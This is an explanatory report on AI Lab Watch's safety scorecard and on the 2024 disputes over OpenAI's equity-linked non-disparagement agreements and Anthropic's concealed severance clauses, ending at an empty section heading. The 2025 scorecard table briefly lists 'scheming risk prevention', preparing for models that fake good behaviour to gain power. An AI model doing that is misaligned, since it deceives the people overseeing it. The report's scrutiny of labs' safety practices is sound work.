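# AI Lab Watch on non-disparagement agreements and whistleblower protections at AI companies

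## What was AI Lab Watch, and what did it ask of companies?

AI Lab Watch was a website that recorded what the leading AI companies did, and failed to do, to keep their systems safe. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone. Its main feature was a scorecard that listed things a careful company would do and graded how far each company did them. Most of the list concerned the technology, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. A small part concerned whether employees could tell someone if they thought their company was running a dangerous risk, and whether they had signed anything that would stop them.

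That part began to seem much more important in May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign away the right to criticise it. Through 2024 and 2025, Stein-Perlman put the same questions to other companies on the site, its blog and LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write.

### Promises of secrecy and promises of silence

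A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise to keep specified information secret. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that bars a person from criticising a company, even truthfully. People often use "NDA" for both. Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)* quotes the journalist Matt Drange, who explains that non-disclosure limits what people can say about their work and to whom, while non-disparagement restricts them from describing the employer in a negative light. Companies can already sue over false statements under defamation law, so a non-disparagement clause gives them extra protection only because it also covers true criticism.

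Suppose an engineer, Mara, leaves an AI company where she saw managers skip a safety test. She has also read the company's published safety policy and thinks it is weak. A non-disclosure agreement bars her from revealing the skipped test, but she can still publish an essay criticizing the policy. If her contract also has a non-disparagement clause, the essay would breach it, even though every fact in the essay is public. If the contract also forbids her to reveal that the clause exists, a reporter who calls her and hears no complaints can't tell whether she has none or isn't allowed to voice them.

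A concealed non-disparagement agreement is one whose existence the signer may not reveal. It misleads people well beyond the signer's own circle, because when hundreds of people leave a company and few complain, others naturally assume there was little to complain about. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post, made this point about OpenAI's former staff and proposed a partial remedy modeled on the "warrant canary", a website notice stating that a company has never received a secret government demand for client data. The company takes the notice down if it receives such a demand. Under the proposal, former employees who were free to speak would say so publicly, and each statement would strengthen the evidence that those who stayed silent were bound by an agreement.

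The inference is still shaky, because someone already released from the clause could look the same from outside as someone still bound by it. One former OpenAI employee wrote in the comments that the company had released them from the clause but that, as they read the contract, they still had to keep the clause's existence secret. They said nothing until the company's HR department gave permission.

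A non-disparagement clause adds less than one might expect for someone who has also promised confidentiality, according to another former OpenAI employee, who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In this commenter's view, the confidentiality agreement already covers whatever a person observed inside a company, so the clause matters only for criticism based on public information. The commenter also described informal pressures, such as the worry that a company might cooperate less on research or make life harder for colleagues who had stayed. If the commenter is right, abolishing non-disparagement clauses would let Mara publish her essay but not disclose the skipped test. She would still need a safe way to report the test, which is why AI Lab Watch's criteria on reporting matter separately from its criterion on non-disparagement.

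### The 2024 scorecard

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) describes the site as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated. Friends gave advice and one did most of the web development, but the judgements were his own. He had first hoped the site would win public attention, but some weeks before the launch he concluded that it was not on course to do so. He published largely to learn from the feedback whether the work was worth continuing.

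Stein-Perlman collected actions that would make a company safer, grouped them into categories, gave each a weight and marked the companies against them. Two of the criteria dealt with reporting, and he quoted both in a comment soon after the launch. The first was that a company should have a "process for staff to escalate concerns about safety". The second was that staff and outsiders should be able to tell the board, and certain other people at the company, about problems with its risk assessment policies or how it applied them, anonymously if they wished. The second is more demanding, because a process that only took complaints to a line manager would not satisfy it.

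Neither the launch post nor the discussion beneath it includes the wording of the non-disparagement criterion. In a critical comment there, Dan H of the Center for AI Safety estimated that the site gave 20% of the points for "internal governance" to companies that did not use non-disparagement agreements, and another 30% for whistleblower policies. Dan H thought this odd, arguing that California law already protects whistleblowers and that the scorecard gave no credit for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. Stein-Perlman thanked Dan H and mentioned "some factual disagreements" without listing them, so the two percentages rest on one reader's count. They are shares of the internal governance category, not of the total score.

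Dan H had a broader complaint, that the scorecard awarded many points for voluntary promises, which companies can easily break. This complaint applies strongly to non-disparagement agreements. An outsider can check whether a company has publicly promised not to use them, but only the people who signed one can reveal whether the company does, and a concealed clause forbids them to. A criterion scored on public information would therefore have missed the worst cases until somebody leaked a contract.

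### Questions that almost nobody answered

On 1 May 2024, Stein-Perlman (2024) published *Questions for labs*, which contained most of a list of questions he had sent the companies a week earlier. At least three companies received this one: "Can you promise that you don't use non-disparagement agreements". The question also covered anything else that might discourage current or past staff or board members from talking candidly about the company. The post marks late additions as new, and this question is unmarked, so he probably sent it in the last week of April, about three weeks before Piper's report on OpenAI.

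The parenthesis makes the request much broader than a ban on non-disparagement clauses. A company that had dropped them but let managers punish candour could not honestly have made the promise. But Stein-Perlman did not yet ask companies to release people who had signed such clauses in earlier years. He asked Anthropic to do that later.

*Questions for labs* also asked companies whether they had a process for staff with safety concerns, and where they had described it. It asked the same about concerns over a company's risk assessment policies or how it carried them out. OpenAI had recently announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and Stein-Perlman asked it for details of the policy behind the hotline.

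He never managed to reach Microsoft. By the time he posted, only one person had replied, speaking in a personal capacity and answering none of his questions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic then sent corrections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on the safety measures its models require, committed the company to setting up a policy for reporting non-compliance. Hatfield-Dodds said that Anthropic had recently formalised that reporting policy, that the policy met both of the scorecard's criteria on raising concerns, and that the next version of the RSP would describe it.

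After this exchange, Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's overall score from 45 to 48. The feedback also covered how often Anthropic tests models already in use, so it is unclear how much of the increase, if any, came from the reporting policy. Outsiders could not yet read the policy and had only an employee's description of it. Neither of the two new facts Stein-Perlman passed on from Hatfield-Dodds concerned non-disparagement.

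### What a good commitment would have looked like

The site also listed companies' public commitments on a page that was separate from the scorecard and did not affect the marks. When AI Lab Watch announced the page to a wider audience, Stein-Perlman added some good commitments that no company had made. One of them, under whistleblower protection, was to "Never use non-disparagement agreements or otherwise discourage people from publishing concerns". He allowed an exception for trade secrets and dangerous information. The announcement does not include the date he first drew up this item.

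It is the clearest statement of what he wanted, and its exception is important. A company could make the promise and keep its non-disclosure agreements, provided it used them to protect real secrets and not to hide embarrassing facts. The commitment leaves open who decides which is which. Mara's skipped test is a fair example of the difficulty, because it is hardly a trade secret, yet most confidentiality agreements would cover it.

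In his general case for commitments, Stein-Perlman argued that a company that does something good should also announce and demonstrate it, because this earns the company credit, makes it more likely to follow through and encourages others to copy it. For measures that would be burdensome and useless if only one company took them, he suggested conditional promises that take effect once rivals make them too. A promise not to gag former staff seems not to need this condition, because it does good even if only one company makes it.

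In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts on LessWrong, Stein-Perlman also suggested that Anthropic, like every lab, should probably encourage its staff to discuss their views with outsiders, as long as they kept secrets and made clear that they were not speaking for the company. Hatfield-Dodds answered that he already felt welcome to do this and often did. But he found it hard to be accurate without breaching confidentiality, so he ran comments past several colleagues before posting, and readers then responded with hostility. Ben Pace, another forum user, wondered whether Anthropic's leaders had made the confidentiality rules strict partly to make public debate harder. Hatfield-Dodds was confident that everyone who set the rules saw that difficulty as a drawback. Neither could prove his point to the other, and the exchange illustrates how little outsiders may hear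 even where staff feel free to talk.

In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees*, Stein-Perlman also announced an experimental service for people working at the companies, including support for potential whistleblowers.

### The row on transparency

In the comments on the launch post, one reader proposed giving transparency its own row on the scorecard. It would cover whether a company encouraged or discouraged whistleblowing, whether it published bad news about safety as well as good, and whether outsiders had enough information to judge its safety culture. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate this. He wrote that criteria should ideally be "objectively evaluable" and rely as little as possible on judgement calls that readers cannot inspect.

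The commenter claimed no expertise but replied with several suggestions. Companies could survey their staff anonymously about safety and publish the results, encourage employees and executives to blog about their disagreements, and reward whistleblowers, financially if necessary, under a published policy. They could also publicly commit to reporting negative safety news. If a manager then withheld a bad result, an employee who revealed it would be exposing a broken promise, which is a stronger basis for whistleblowing than a private sense that something is wrong.

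Several of these ideas easily pass Stein-Perlman's test. Whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, for example, is a yes-or-no question. But the test cannot measure whether anyone at the company trusts the policy enough to use it. Of all the suggestions, only the anonymous survey comes close to measuring that.

### The 2025 scorecard

In spring 2025, AI Lab Watch replaced its scorecard with one Stein-Perlman had redone from scratch. By July, it rated seven companies in seven categories.

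| Category | Weight | What companies should do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | Test whether models have dangerous capabilities |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour to gain power |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | Publish safety research and help outside researchers |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | Prepare to block catastrophic misuse by customers |
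| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | Prepare to protect models and code from the most capable attackers |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | Share information on incidents, risks and capabilities |
| Planning | 6% | Plan for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon |

A company's overall score is the weighted sum of its category scores. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch showed an overall score of 27% for Anthropic. About 12 of those points came from its 44% for risk assessment, between 9 and 10 from its 68% for safety research, and about 6 from the other five categories combined. Google DeepMind had 21% and OpenAI 17%. No other company scored above 5%.

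The seven weights add up to 100%, so internal governance no longer had its own category, and none of the category descriptions mentions whistleblowing, internal reporting or non-disparagement. One of the categories may have included a criterion on staff speech, most likely risk information sharing, which carried only 8% of the total. Judging by the descriptions alone, a company could have barred all departing staff from criticising it without losing any marks. The new scorecard is therefore poor evidence of whether a company treated staff who wanted to criticise it well or badly.

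In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He also wrote on the homepage, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". When one reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed real information and were better than any substitute then available. Another reader asked what a score of 100% or 37% meant, which was a reasonable question because the scores depended on one person's weights.

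He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, saying that he might return to it or hand it to someone else. Other scorecards now grade how companies treat staff who speak up. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable in quality, but judged that the company undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

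## What did OpenAI make departing staff sign, and whom did it release?

OpenAI told departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement or risk losing equity they had already earned. Piper first reported this in Vox on 17 May 2024, the week two leaders of the company's safety research resigned. Within days OpenAI apologised, removed the agreement from its standard exit papers and began to release former staff from it. It probably released most of them, but very few said so publicly, and the best evidence is what former employees told Piper in private.

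### How the agreement worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity that often made up most of what they expected to earn. Anyone who left had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned, which people at startups tend to regard as permanently theirs. In a general release, a departing employee gives up legal claims against the employer, for example over a dismissal, so a new recruit who read the condition would have had little reason to think it concerned criticism.

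The document that OpenAI sent departing staff went much further. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would breach it. The contract extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* show that anyone who broke it would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Signers also promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with its staff, suppliers or investors. In return for signing, they kept equity they already owned.

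In two cases that Piper examined, departing staff had seven days to sign before the papers expired, although the equity condition allowed 60 days. When one person asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

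After one former employee refused to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI's new papers dropped the warning that he could lose his units. Instead, unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their shares. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had not cancelled anyone's equity. But because it was not listed on a stock exchange, someone shut out of tender offers could own units worth millions of dollars on paper and have no practical way to sell them.

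Most departing staff signed the non-disparagement agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused, expecting to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. By refusing, he kept his right to criticise OpenAI, though he still had a duty to keep its secrets.

It is less clear how much the clause changed what people said. The former employee who had moved to METR wrote under the *Canaries* post that fear of a financial penalty had never affected their decisions. They had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and later legal advice suggested a court was unlikely to enforce the agreement. But they thought having signed it probably had some effect, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their word.

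### What Altman said and what he had signed

On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology. He acknowledged a provision about cancelling equity, said the company had never used it, and wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening".

Four days later Piper published leaked documents that made this hard to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the company that held OpenAI's equity. The papers let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and choose who could take part in tender offers. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter setting out the 60-day condition. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Exit papers from as late as 29 April 2024 still contained such terms.

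Stein-Perlman set out the contradictions in a short LessWrong post. He conceded that Altman might not read everything he signs, but thought this document seemed quite important. He also called it misleading for Altman to say that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, since the company had apparently threatened to claw it back or block its sale whenever someone left.

The second point, about the threats, is stronger. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know about the terms, but not that he read them. Piper had the emails, so the evidence of threats doesn't depend on what anyone knew or intended. Altman's statement about clawbacks may have been literally true, but OpenAI wouldn't need to carry out the threat if it persuaded nearly everyone to sign.

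One commenter on the post at first defended OpenAI, arguing that vested shares belong to the employee and guessing that the dispute was about unvested ones. After reading about the leaked documents, the commenter withdrew the defence and called OpenAI an outlier for making even vested equity conditional.

### The release and its exceptions

OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement" to release them from their non-disparagement obligations. Stein-Perlman called this "great news" in his post, but noted that the promise could cover far fewer people than it seemed to if a substantial number had signed non-standard agreements. Another commenter guessed that it covered only two to four recent departures.

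OpenAI later issued a fuller public statement, which Stein-Perlman added to his post. The company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and release former employees from theirs "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company and the employee had each promised not to criticise the other. OpenAI did not say in the statement how many people this exception covered.

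Altman and other executives took questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees, promising not to cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also confirmed that it was releasing "a majority of past employees" from non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees* reported that Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full memo on X.

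OpenAI's messages to former employees differed, so they settled less than Carr suggested. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which left the obligation in place. The person who had asked HR for permission to mention the clause had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before it offered equity. OpenAI released that person, but only from the non-disparagement clause and a non-solicitation clause, which typically bars a former employee from recruiting colleagues. The former employee at METR also received a limited release by email, and pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides.

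These gaps probably matter more in law than in practice. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had been bound by one of the agreements, argued that enforcing one would have made OpenAI look extremely bad. Doing so after its public promise would have looked even worse. But this deters OpenAI only to the extent that it cares about its reputation.

### Did silence mean that people were still bound?

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested a way to test whether the release was real. The commenter reasoned that various people who had left OpenAI would probably criticise it if they could, so if they had been released, most of them would soon say so. If they didn't, readers could infer that OpenAI had lied or been misleading.

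*Canaries*, in a version that includes an edit dated 1 June 2024, estimates that over 500 people might have signed. By then, about a week after OpenAI's message, it counts only five who had publicly reported being released. Neither figure is exact. The first comes from an incomplete list of former staff, and the writers removed some people who said they had never signed. The second conflicts with a footnote that counts seven people who had reported being free of the terms, including four who had never been subject to them, which would leave three released, not five.

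OpenAI had failed the thread's test. Piper disagreed in the comments on *Canaries*. She was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted", and said the overwhelming majority of people who received the email made no immediate public comment. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her they were free, as did many others. Nobody had told her they were still bound, and she thought it reasonably likely that such a person would have contacted her anonymously.

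Piper's evidence is better than the count. The people who talked to her were not a random sample, but she saw nothing they had in common that would have let OpenAI release them and quietly leave out most of the others. The test also assumed that people who had been released would want to announce it. Hilton said that some still worried about retaliation, some were taking their time, and many did not want to criticise a former employer or join a public controversy.

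Piper knew of no one who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive one, but in every case she knew of, they could get a release if they knew to write to OpenAI's HR department.

One person questioning Piper was more worried about a few former employees who now held positions of public trust than about the hundreds of others who had left. *Canaries* had named several people who might be bound, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. The post offered no evidence that either had signed. Piper did not know whether anyone on the list had ever been subject to an agreement, but she guessed that any who had been were since released.

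Hilton thought the post exaggerated the danger. He read the interference clause as a ban on taking OpenAI's business relationships, not on anything that might lower the company's value, and he doubted that most of these jobs involved criticising companies. Another commenter replied that the problem was credibility, because outsiders would be unwise to rely on an official's sworn statement that the agreement had never affected their work, even if it were true. This seems right, since readers of an official's work cannot allow for a conflict of interest that the official has promised to hide.

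### What the May statements left open

Mutual agreements were the clearest exception. Piper said they included the one signed by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, and probably those of Anthropic's leaders. Hilton similarly guessed that the exception applied to the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people. If so, it covered few people, but they included some of those who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

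Access to share sales was also uncertain. When Piper asked whether OpenAI would shut people out of tender offers, a spokesperson answered that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This did not address people who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. Piper urged OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from sales for either reason. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested that OpenAI could also buy back units at what it called fair market value, which its promise not to cancel them would not prevent.

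### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The Washington Post (2024) reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators. A severance agreement offers a departing employee money in return for promises.

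The SEC has rules against agreements that discourage people from going to regulators. Whistleblower Network News reported that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC. A 1 July letter asked the agency's chair for swift enforcement, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office released the letter, said OpenAI's practices appeared to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and from claiming compensation they were due.

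The release in May did not resolve this complaint, which also covered current employees' contracts. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive provisions and, if it had, requested a copy of the new agreements by 15 August. Such a copy would have been better evidence than forum comments. OpenAI later published a Raising Concerns Policy for its staff. The reports from that summer show what the whistleblowers alleged, but not whether the SEC opened an investigation or found a violation.

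### David Robinson's departure

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left after three and a half years and criticised the company in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026) and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

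Robinson's essay does not prove that OpenAI has dropped the old agreement, which forbade this kind of criticism, because it does not show what he signed when he left. He may have signed nothing, a release with no non-disparagement clause, or a clause that he chose to ignore or that OpenAI chose not to enforce. Jan Leike, one of the two safety leaders who resigned in May 2024, publicly accused OpenAI of moving away from a safety-focused culture even before the company had announced any release, on the same day that Piper's first article appeared.

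OpenAI still appears to enforce its confidentiality rules. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensationalist Chinese account of Robinson's essay, reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers days earlier, accusing them of leaking.

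## What did Anthropic admit, and how far did it release people?

Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that it had put non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements by default. It allowed everyone who had signed one to say so, and promised not to enforce the clauses against people raising safety concerns. It did not announce that it was releasing everyone from the clauses, though it fully released at least one person who asked.

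### Habryka's claim

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the practice public in *Habryka's Shortform Feed*. Citing private information he could not share, he wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about the company or anything that might hurt its business, and never to tell anyone about the commitment. Habryka knew of no threat to vested equity like OpenAI's, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

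Readers could not verify most of this. Habryka would not estimate how often it had happened, or say whether his source had broken a contract by talking to him. He used "employee" for both current and former staff to make his sources harder to identify. One Anthropic employee first thought he meant that everyone had signed, so he added "at least some".

Current Anthropic staff replied that they had not signed non-disparagement agreements. Another commenter pointed out that this was weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff hadn't seen their agreement until they left. Someone who had left Anthropic in June 2023 gave stronger evidence. That person had neither signed nor been offered such an agreement, so Anthropic evidently did not ask everyone who left to sign one.

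One commenter called the news disappointing and set out an "ask-for-Anthropic". This was probably Stein-Perlman, who used almost the same name for a longer list of requests. The commenter wanted Anthropic to explain when it had asked, or might ask, people to accept non-disparagement obligations. If its reasons were bad, the commenter said, Anthropic should release those people and change its policy. The commenter accepted that the clauses might sometimes be reasonable, but could not imagine a good reason for keeping them secret.

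### McCandlish's answer

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied from a new, unverified account. Jack Clark, another cofounder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position. *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies* includes two comments that differ greatly in how much they helped former staff.

| Subject | Anthropic's position in July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Equity | It had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity |
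| Past use | It had included the clauses by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the US |
| Future use | Since 1 June it had been removing them from its standard agreements |
| Secrecy | Anyone who had signed could now say so, even if a non-disclosure term had forbidden it |
| Safety concerns | It would not enforce past agreements against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic |
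| Mutual agreements | It would go on honouring its own obligations under them |

Anthropic's position on mutual agreements differs from the exception in OpenAI's release. McCandlish wrote that the company would honour "all of Anthropic's" obligations, which most naturally means that it would keep its own promises not to criticise people. He did not say that those people were still barred from criticising Anthropic.

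The promise about future use covers only "standard agreements", so Anthropic could have dropped the non-disparagement clause from its templates and still negotiated one with a particular person.

If Anthropic began removing the clauses on 1 June, it started about two weeks after Piper's first article on OpenAI and some weeks before Habryka forced it to respond. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a long critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the company changed course only once its practice became public. McCandlish's account is compatible with part of that charge. Anthropic may well have started changing its templates in June, but it told the public nothing until July. One commenter asked why it had not spoken up when the OpenAI story broke.

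McCandlish called severance agreements and foreign contracts "narrow cases". Habryka objected that a clause included by default in every severance agreement was hardly narrow. Another commenter answered that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss or lay off, and Habryka conceded that this would make the description much more accurate. He asked McCandlish whether people who resigned had also been offered severance, and under what conditions. McCandlish did not reply.

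Stein-Perlman replied "yay" to two of McCandlish's points, apparently those about equity and the freedom to disclose, and added that if he ran Anthropic he "just wouldn't use non-disparagement". McCandlish had also invited people to keep up the pressure, so Stein-Perlman listed three other things he wanted from the company, none of them about contracts.

### Were the agreements "unclear"?

McCandlish said Anthropic regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear" about whether signers could mention them. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie" because the agreements he had seen plainly forbade signers from mentioning them.

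Neel Nanda, who researches how AI models work internally, had signed a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic. He left in mid-2022 after six months there, with a cash payment. He later published the wording in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. Both sides had agreed to keep the "terms and existence of this agreement" confidential, with some exceptions. Nanda wrote that he could see no way to misread it.

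"Unclear" was the wrong word for at least one agreement, though it may have been right for others, since McCandlish wrote only that some were unclear. Whether he lied depends on what he knew, and Nanda said he would not be very surprised if McCandlish had never heard of Nanda's agreement. If he hadn't, he has a better excuse than Anthropic, which had adopted the statement as its official position and could have checked its own files first.

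When Habryka pressed him, McCandlish said Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Habryka wanted a plain statement that it had, but didn't get one. Another commenter thought Habryka was asking for too much, since everyone understood what a spokesperson meant by "unclear" and he had already won the point.

Nanda doubted that he was the person Habryka had in mind. If he was right, Anthropic made concealed agreements with at least two people. He had no clear evidence of any others, though he said this was not strong evidence that there were none.

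### What Nanda had agreed to

The clause Nanda published barred each side from making any "disparaging or untrue remark" about the other. Because of the "or", it covered even true criticism. It made exceptions for disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law, for reporting crimes to the police or breaches of regulations to a regulator, and for taking part in investigations. Nanda would still have breached the clause by publishing an essay like Mara's.

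In other ways Anthropic treated him well. It paid for an independent lawyer to explain the agreement and negotiate changes for him, and offered to pay for one he chose himself. He got some terms changed but did not challenge the secrecy requirement or the ban on criticism. He later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign.

After Habryka's post, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him, and it lifted both his non-disparagement clause and his confidentiality clause. His agreement bound both sides, so he might not have been released under OpenAI's policy, which made an exception for mutual agreements. Nanda then said he had little to disparage. He said he was broadly a fan of the company, but worried that it was too willing to advance the most capable models and intensify the race between labs, and that it had not explained its change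 of approach clearly enough in public.

### Non-enforcement and release

When McCandlish's statement appeared, Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce its agreements on everything except safety. He found this surprising because a company that thought it wrong to bind future staff should presumably want to free past staff too. Anthropic fully released Nanda from his own agreement, but he noted that its position on other people "remains unclear".

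Anthropic's promise not to enforce the agreements, like some of OpenAI's messages, left people bound by them. Those people also had to rely on a comment on a web forum, which future managers might interpret differently.

Anthropic's promise was also limited to concerns about safety. Mara's essay on a safety policy would clearly qualify. An essay on how Anthropic lobbies against regulation might qualify, and one on how it treats its staff probably would not. Nanda's complaint about the race between labs is borderline, since Anthropic could call it a disagreement over business strategy. Someone with a borderline criticism would have to guess how Anthropic would classify it, and the cautious choice would be to say nothing.

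McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would "welcome that feedback", which leaves open whether he meant criticism in public or only complaints to the company.

The permission to disclose was broader and probably did more good. It applied to everyone who had signed, whatever they wanted to talk about, so former employees could answer honestly when outsiders asked about an agreement. But it helped only people who heard about it. OpenAI wrote to most of its former staff to release them, while McCandlish told people with concerns to email Anthropic's HR department. Nanda encouraged others to send that email but could not promise them the same result.

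### Was this just ordinary severance?

Anthropic's best defender in the thread was a commenter who had founded a startup. The commenter had received two severance letter templates, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm. Both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, as did the first three templates that turned up in a web search. The commenter also estimated that 70–80% of startups use non-disparagement clauses and 80–90% use confidentiality clauses, but these figures came from Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, and deserve little weight.

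Companies have reasons for non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Dismissals are often messy, and a former employee can tell their side in public while the company can't easily reply without revealing things about other staff or risking a lawsuit. Confidentiality keeps colleagues from learning what someone received and demanding the same. On this view, nobody at Anthropic had to plan to keep the ban on criticism secret, because a standard confidentiality clause covers the whole agreement.

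The commenter's strongest point was that someone who turned down ordinary severance would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned. OpenAI had threatened equity that people already owned, whereas Anthropic offered money in exchange for silence, and people could refuse. This is a real moral difference, and Nanda, who had no equity to lose, also thought that Anthropic had not acted that badly.

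It does less to answer Habryka's complaint about public debate. A reader who hears no criticism from a former employee is equally misled whether the company paid for the silence or got it with a threat. Another commenter pointed out that a much narrower contract would protect a company from disputes over dismissals. The company could pay people not to complain about being fired, but let them say that they had signed the contract and criticise the company years later using public information.

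How much blame Anthropic deserves may also depend on who chose the clauses. Kave, another forum user, thought the matter somewhat less serious if a lawyer had added them unprompted and no departing employee had ever objected. It would be much worse if Anthropic's leaders had asked for them or refused to remove them. *What could be more topical* reports that at least one employee did object and that Anthropic refused. If true, that weakens the defence considerably, but the critique does not name its source and is hostile to Anthropic throughout.

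McCandlish called the terms standard but did not rely on that as a defence. He wrote that "standard corporate best practices won't cut it when the stakes are this high".

### Item 10

Stein-Perlman returned to the subject in *Asks for Anthropic*, a numbered list of requests that he published before Anthropic revised its RSP in October 2024. He thought Anthropic was the best of the leading labs on safety, and he addressed the list to it because it was the most likely to listen. In item 10, he wrote that Anthropic, like all labs, should "fully release everyone from nondisparagement agreements" and not use them in future. This would have removed both limits in McCandlish's statement, the one to safety concerns and the one to standard agreements.

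He put it under "Minor stuff", below stronger safeguards for dangerous models, access for outside auditors, better security and Anthropic's lobbying. Two and a half days later he added a note saying that the list was fine but that publishing it had been "a poor use of everyone's attention". He regretted only publishing the list, which is no reason to think he had changed his mind about item 10.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the Anthropic employee who had corrected the scorecard in May, had received most of the list two weeks before it appeared. He shared it with colleagues but declined to answer point by point, and he did not mention item 10. He wrote that many of the requests were impossible to carry out, and that telling Anthropic to do more of something was rarely useful because it had usually considered the matter and chosen what it thought was the best available trade-off.

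His objection applies well to some items on the list. For example, nobody had yet established standards for auditing AI safety, so a request to let auditors in raised hard questions about whom to admit and what to show them. The objection does not apply to item 10, a request that Anthropic do for everyone what it had already done for Nanda. Stein-Perlman later marked the item on rewards for reporting flaws in models as "Done!", but did not mark item 10 that way.

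### The promise in the RSP

Anthropic partly restricted non-disparagement agreements in its next RSP, which AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* lists as taking effect on 15 October 2024. In the section on internal governance, the company promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, former employees or job candidates in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Anyone who signed an agreement with such a clause would still be free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause existed.

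This improved on McCandlish's comment because it was company policy and referred to raising concerns publicly, which settled the doubt about "feedback". It also ruled out concealed non-disparagement agreements, the practice Habryka had exposed. But it still allowed Anthropic to pay people not to criticise it on other subjects, so it fell short of item 10.

Anthropic can remove promises from the RSP. *What could be more topical* accuses the company of quietly dropping other commitments, including one to plan for a pause in developing more powerful models. According to the critique, in October 2024 Anthropic also removed a promise to define its tests for each new level of danger in advance, and acknowledged this only in the list of changes attached to the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1.

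Anthropic has since reorganised the whole document. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and covers recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. The 2024 promise binds Anthropic now only if the current version repeats it, so the older wording alone does not establish what the company owes someone who leaves today.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

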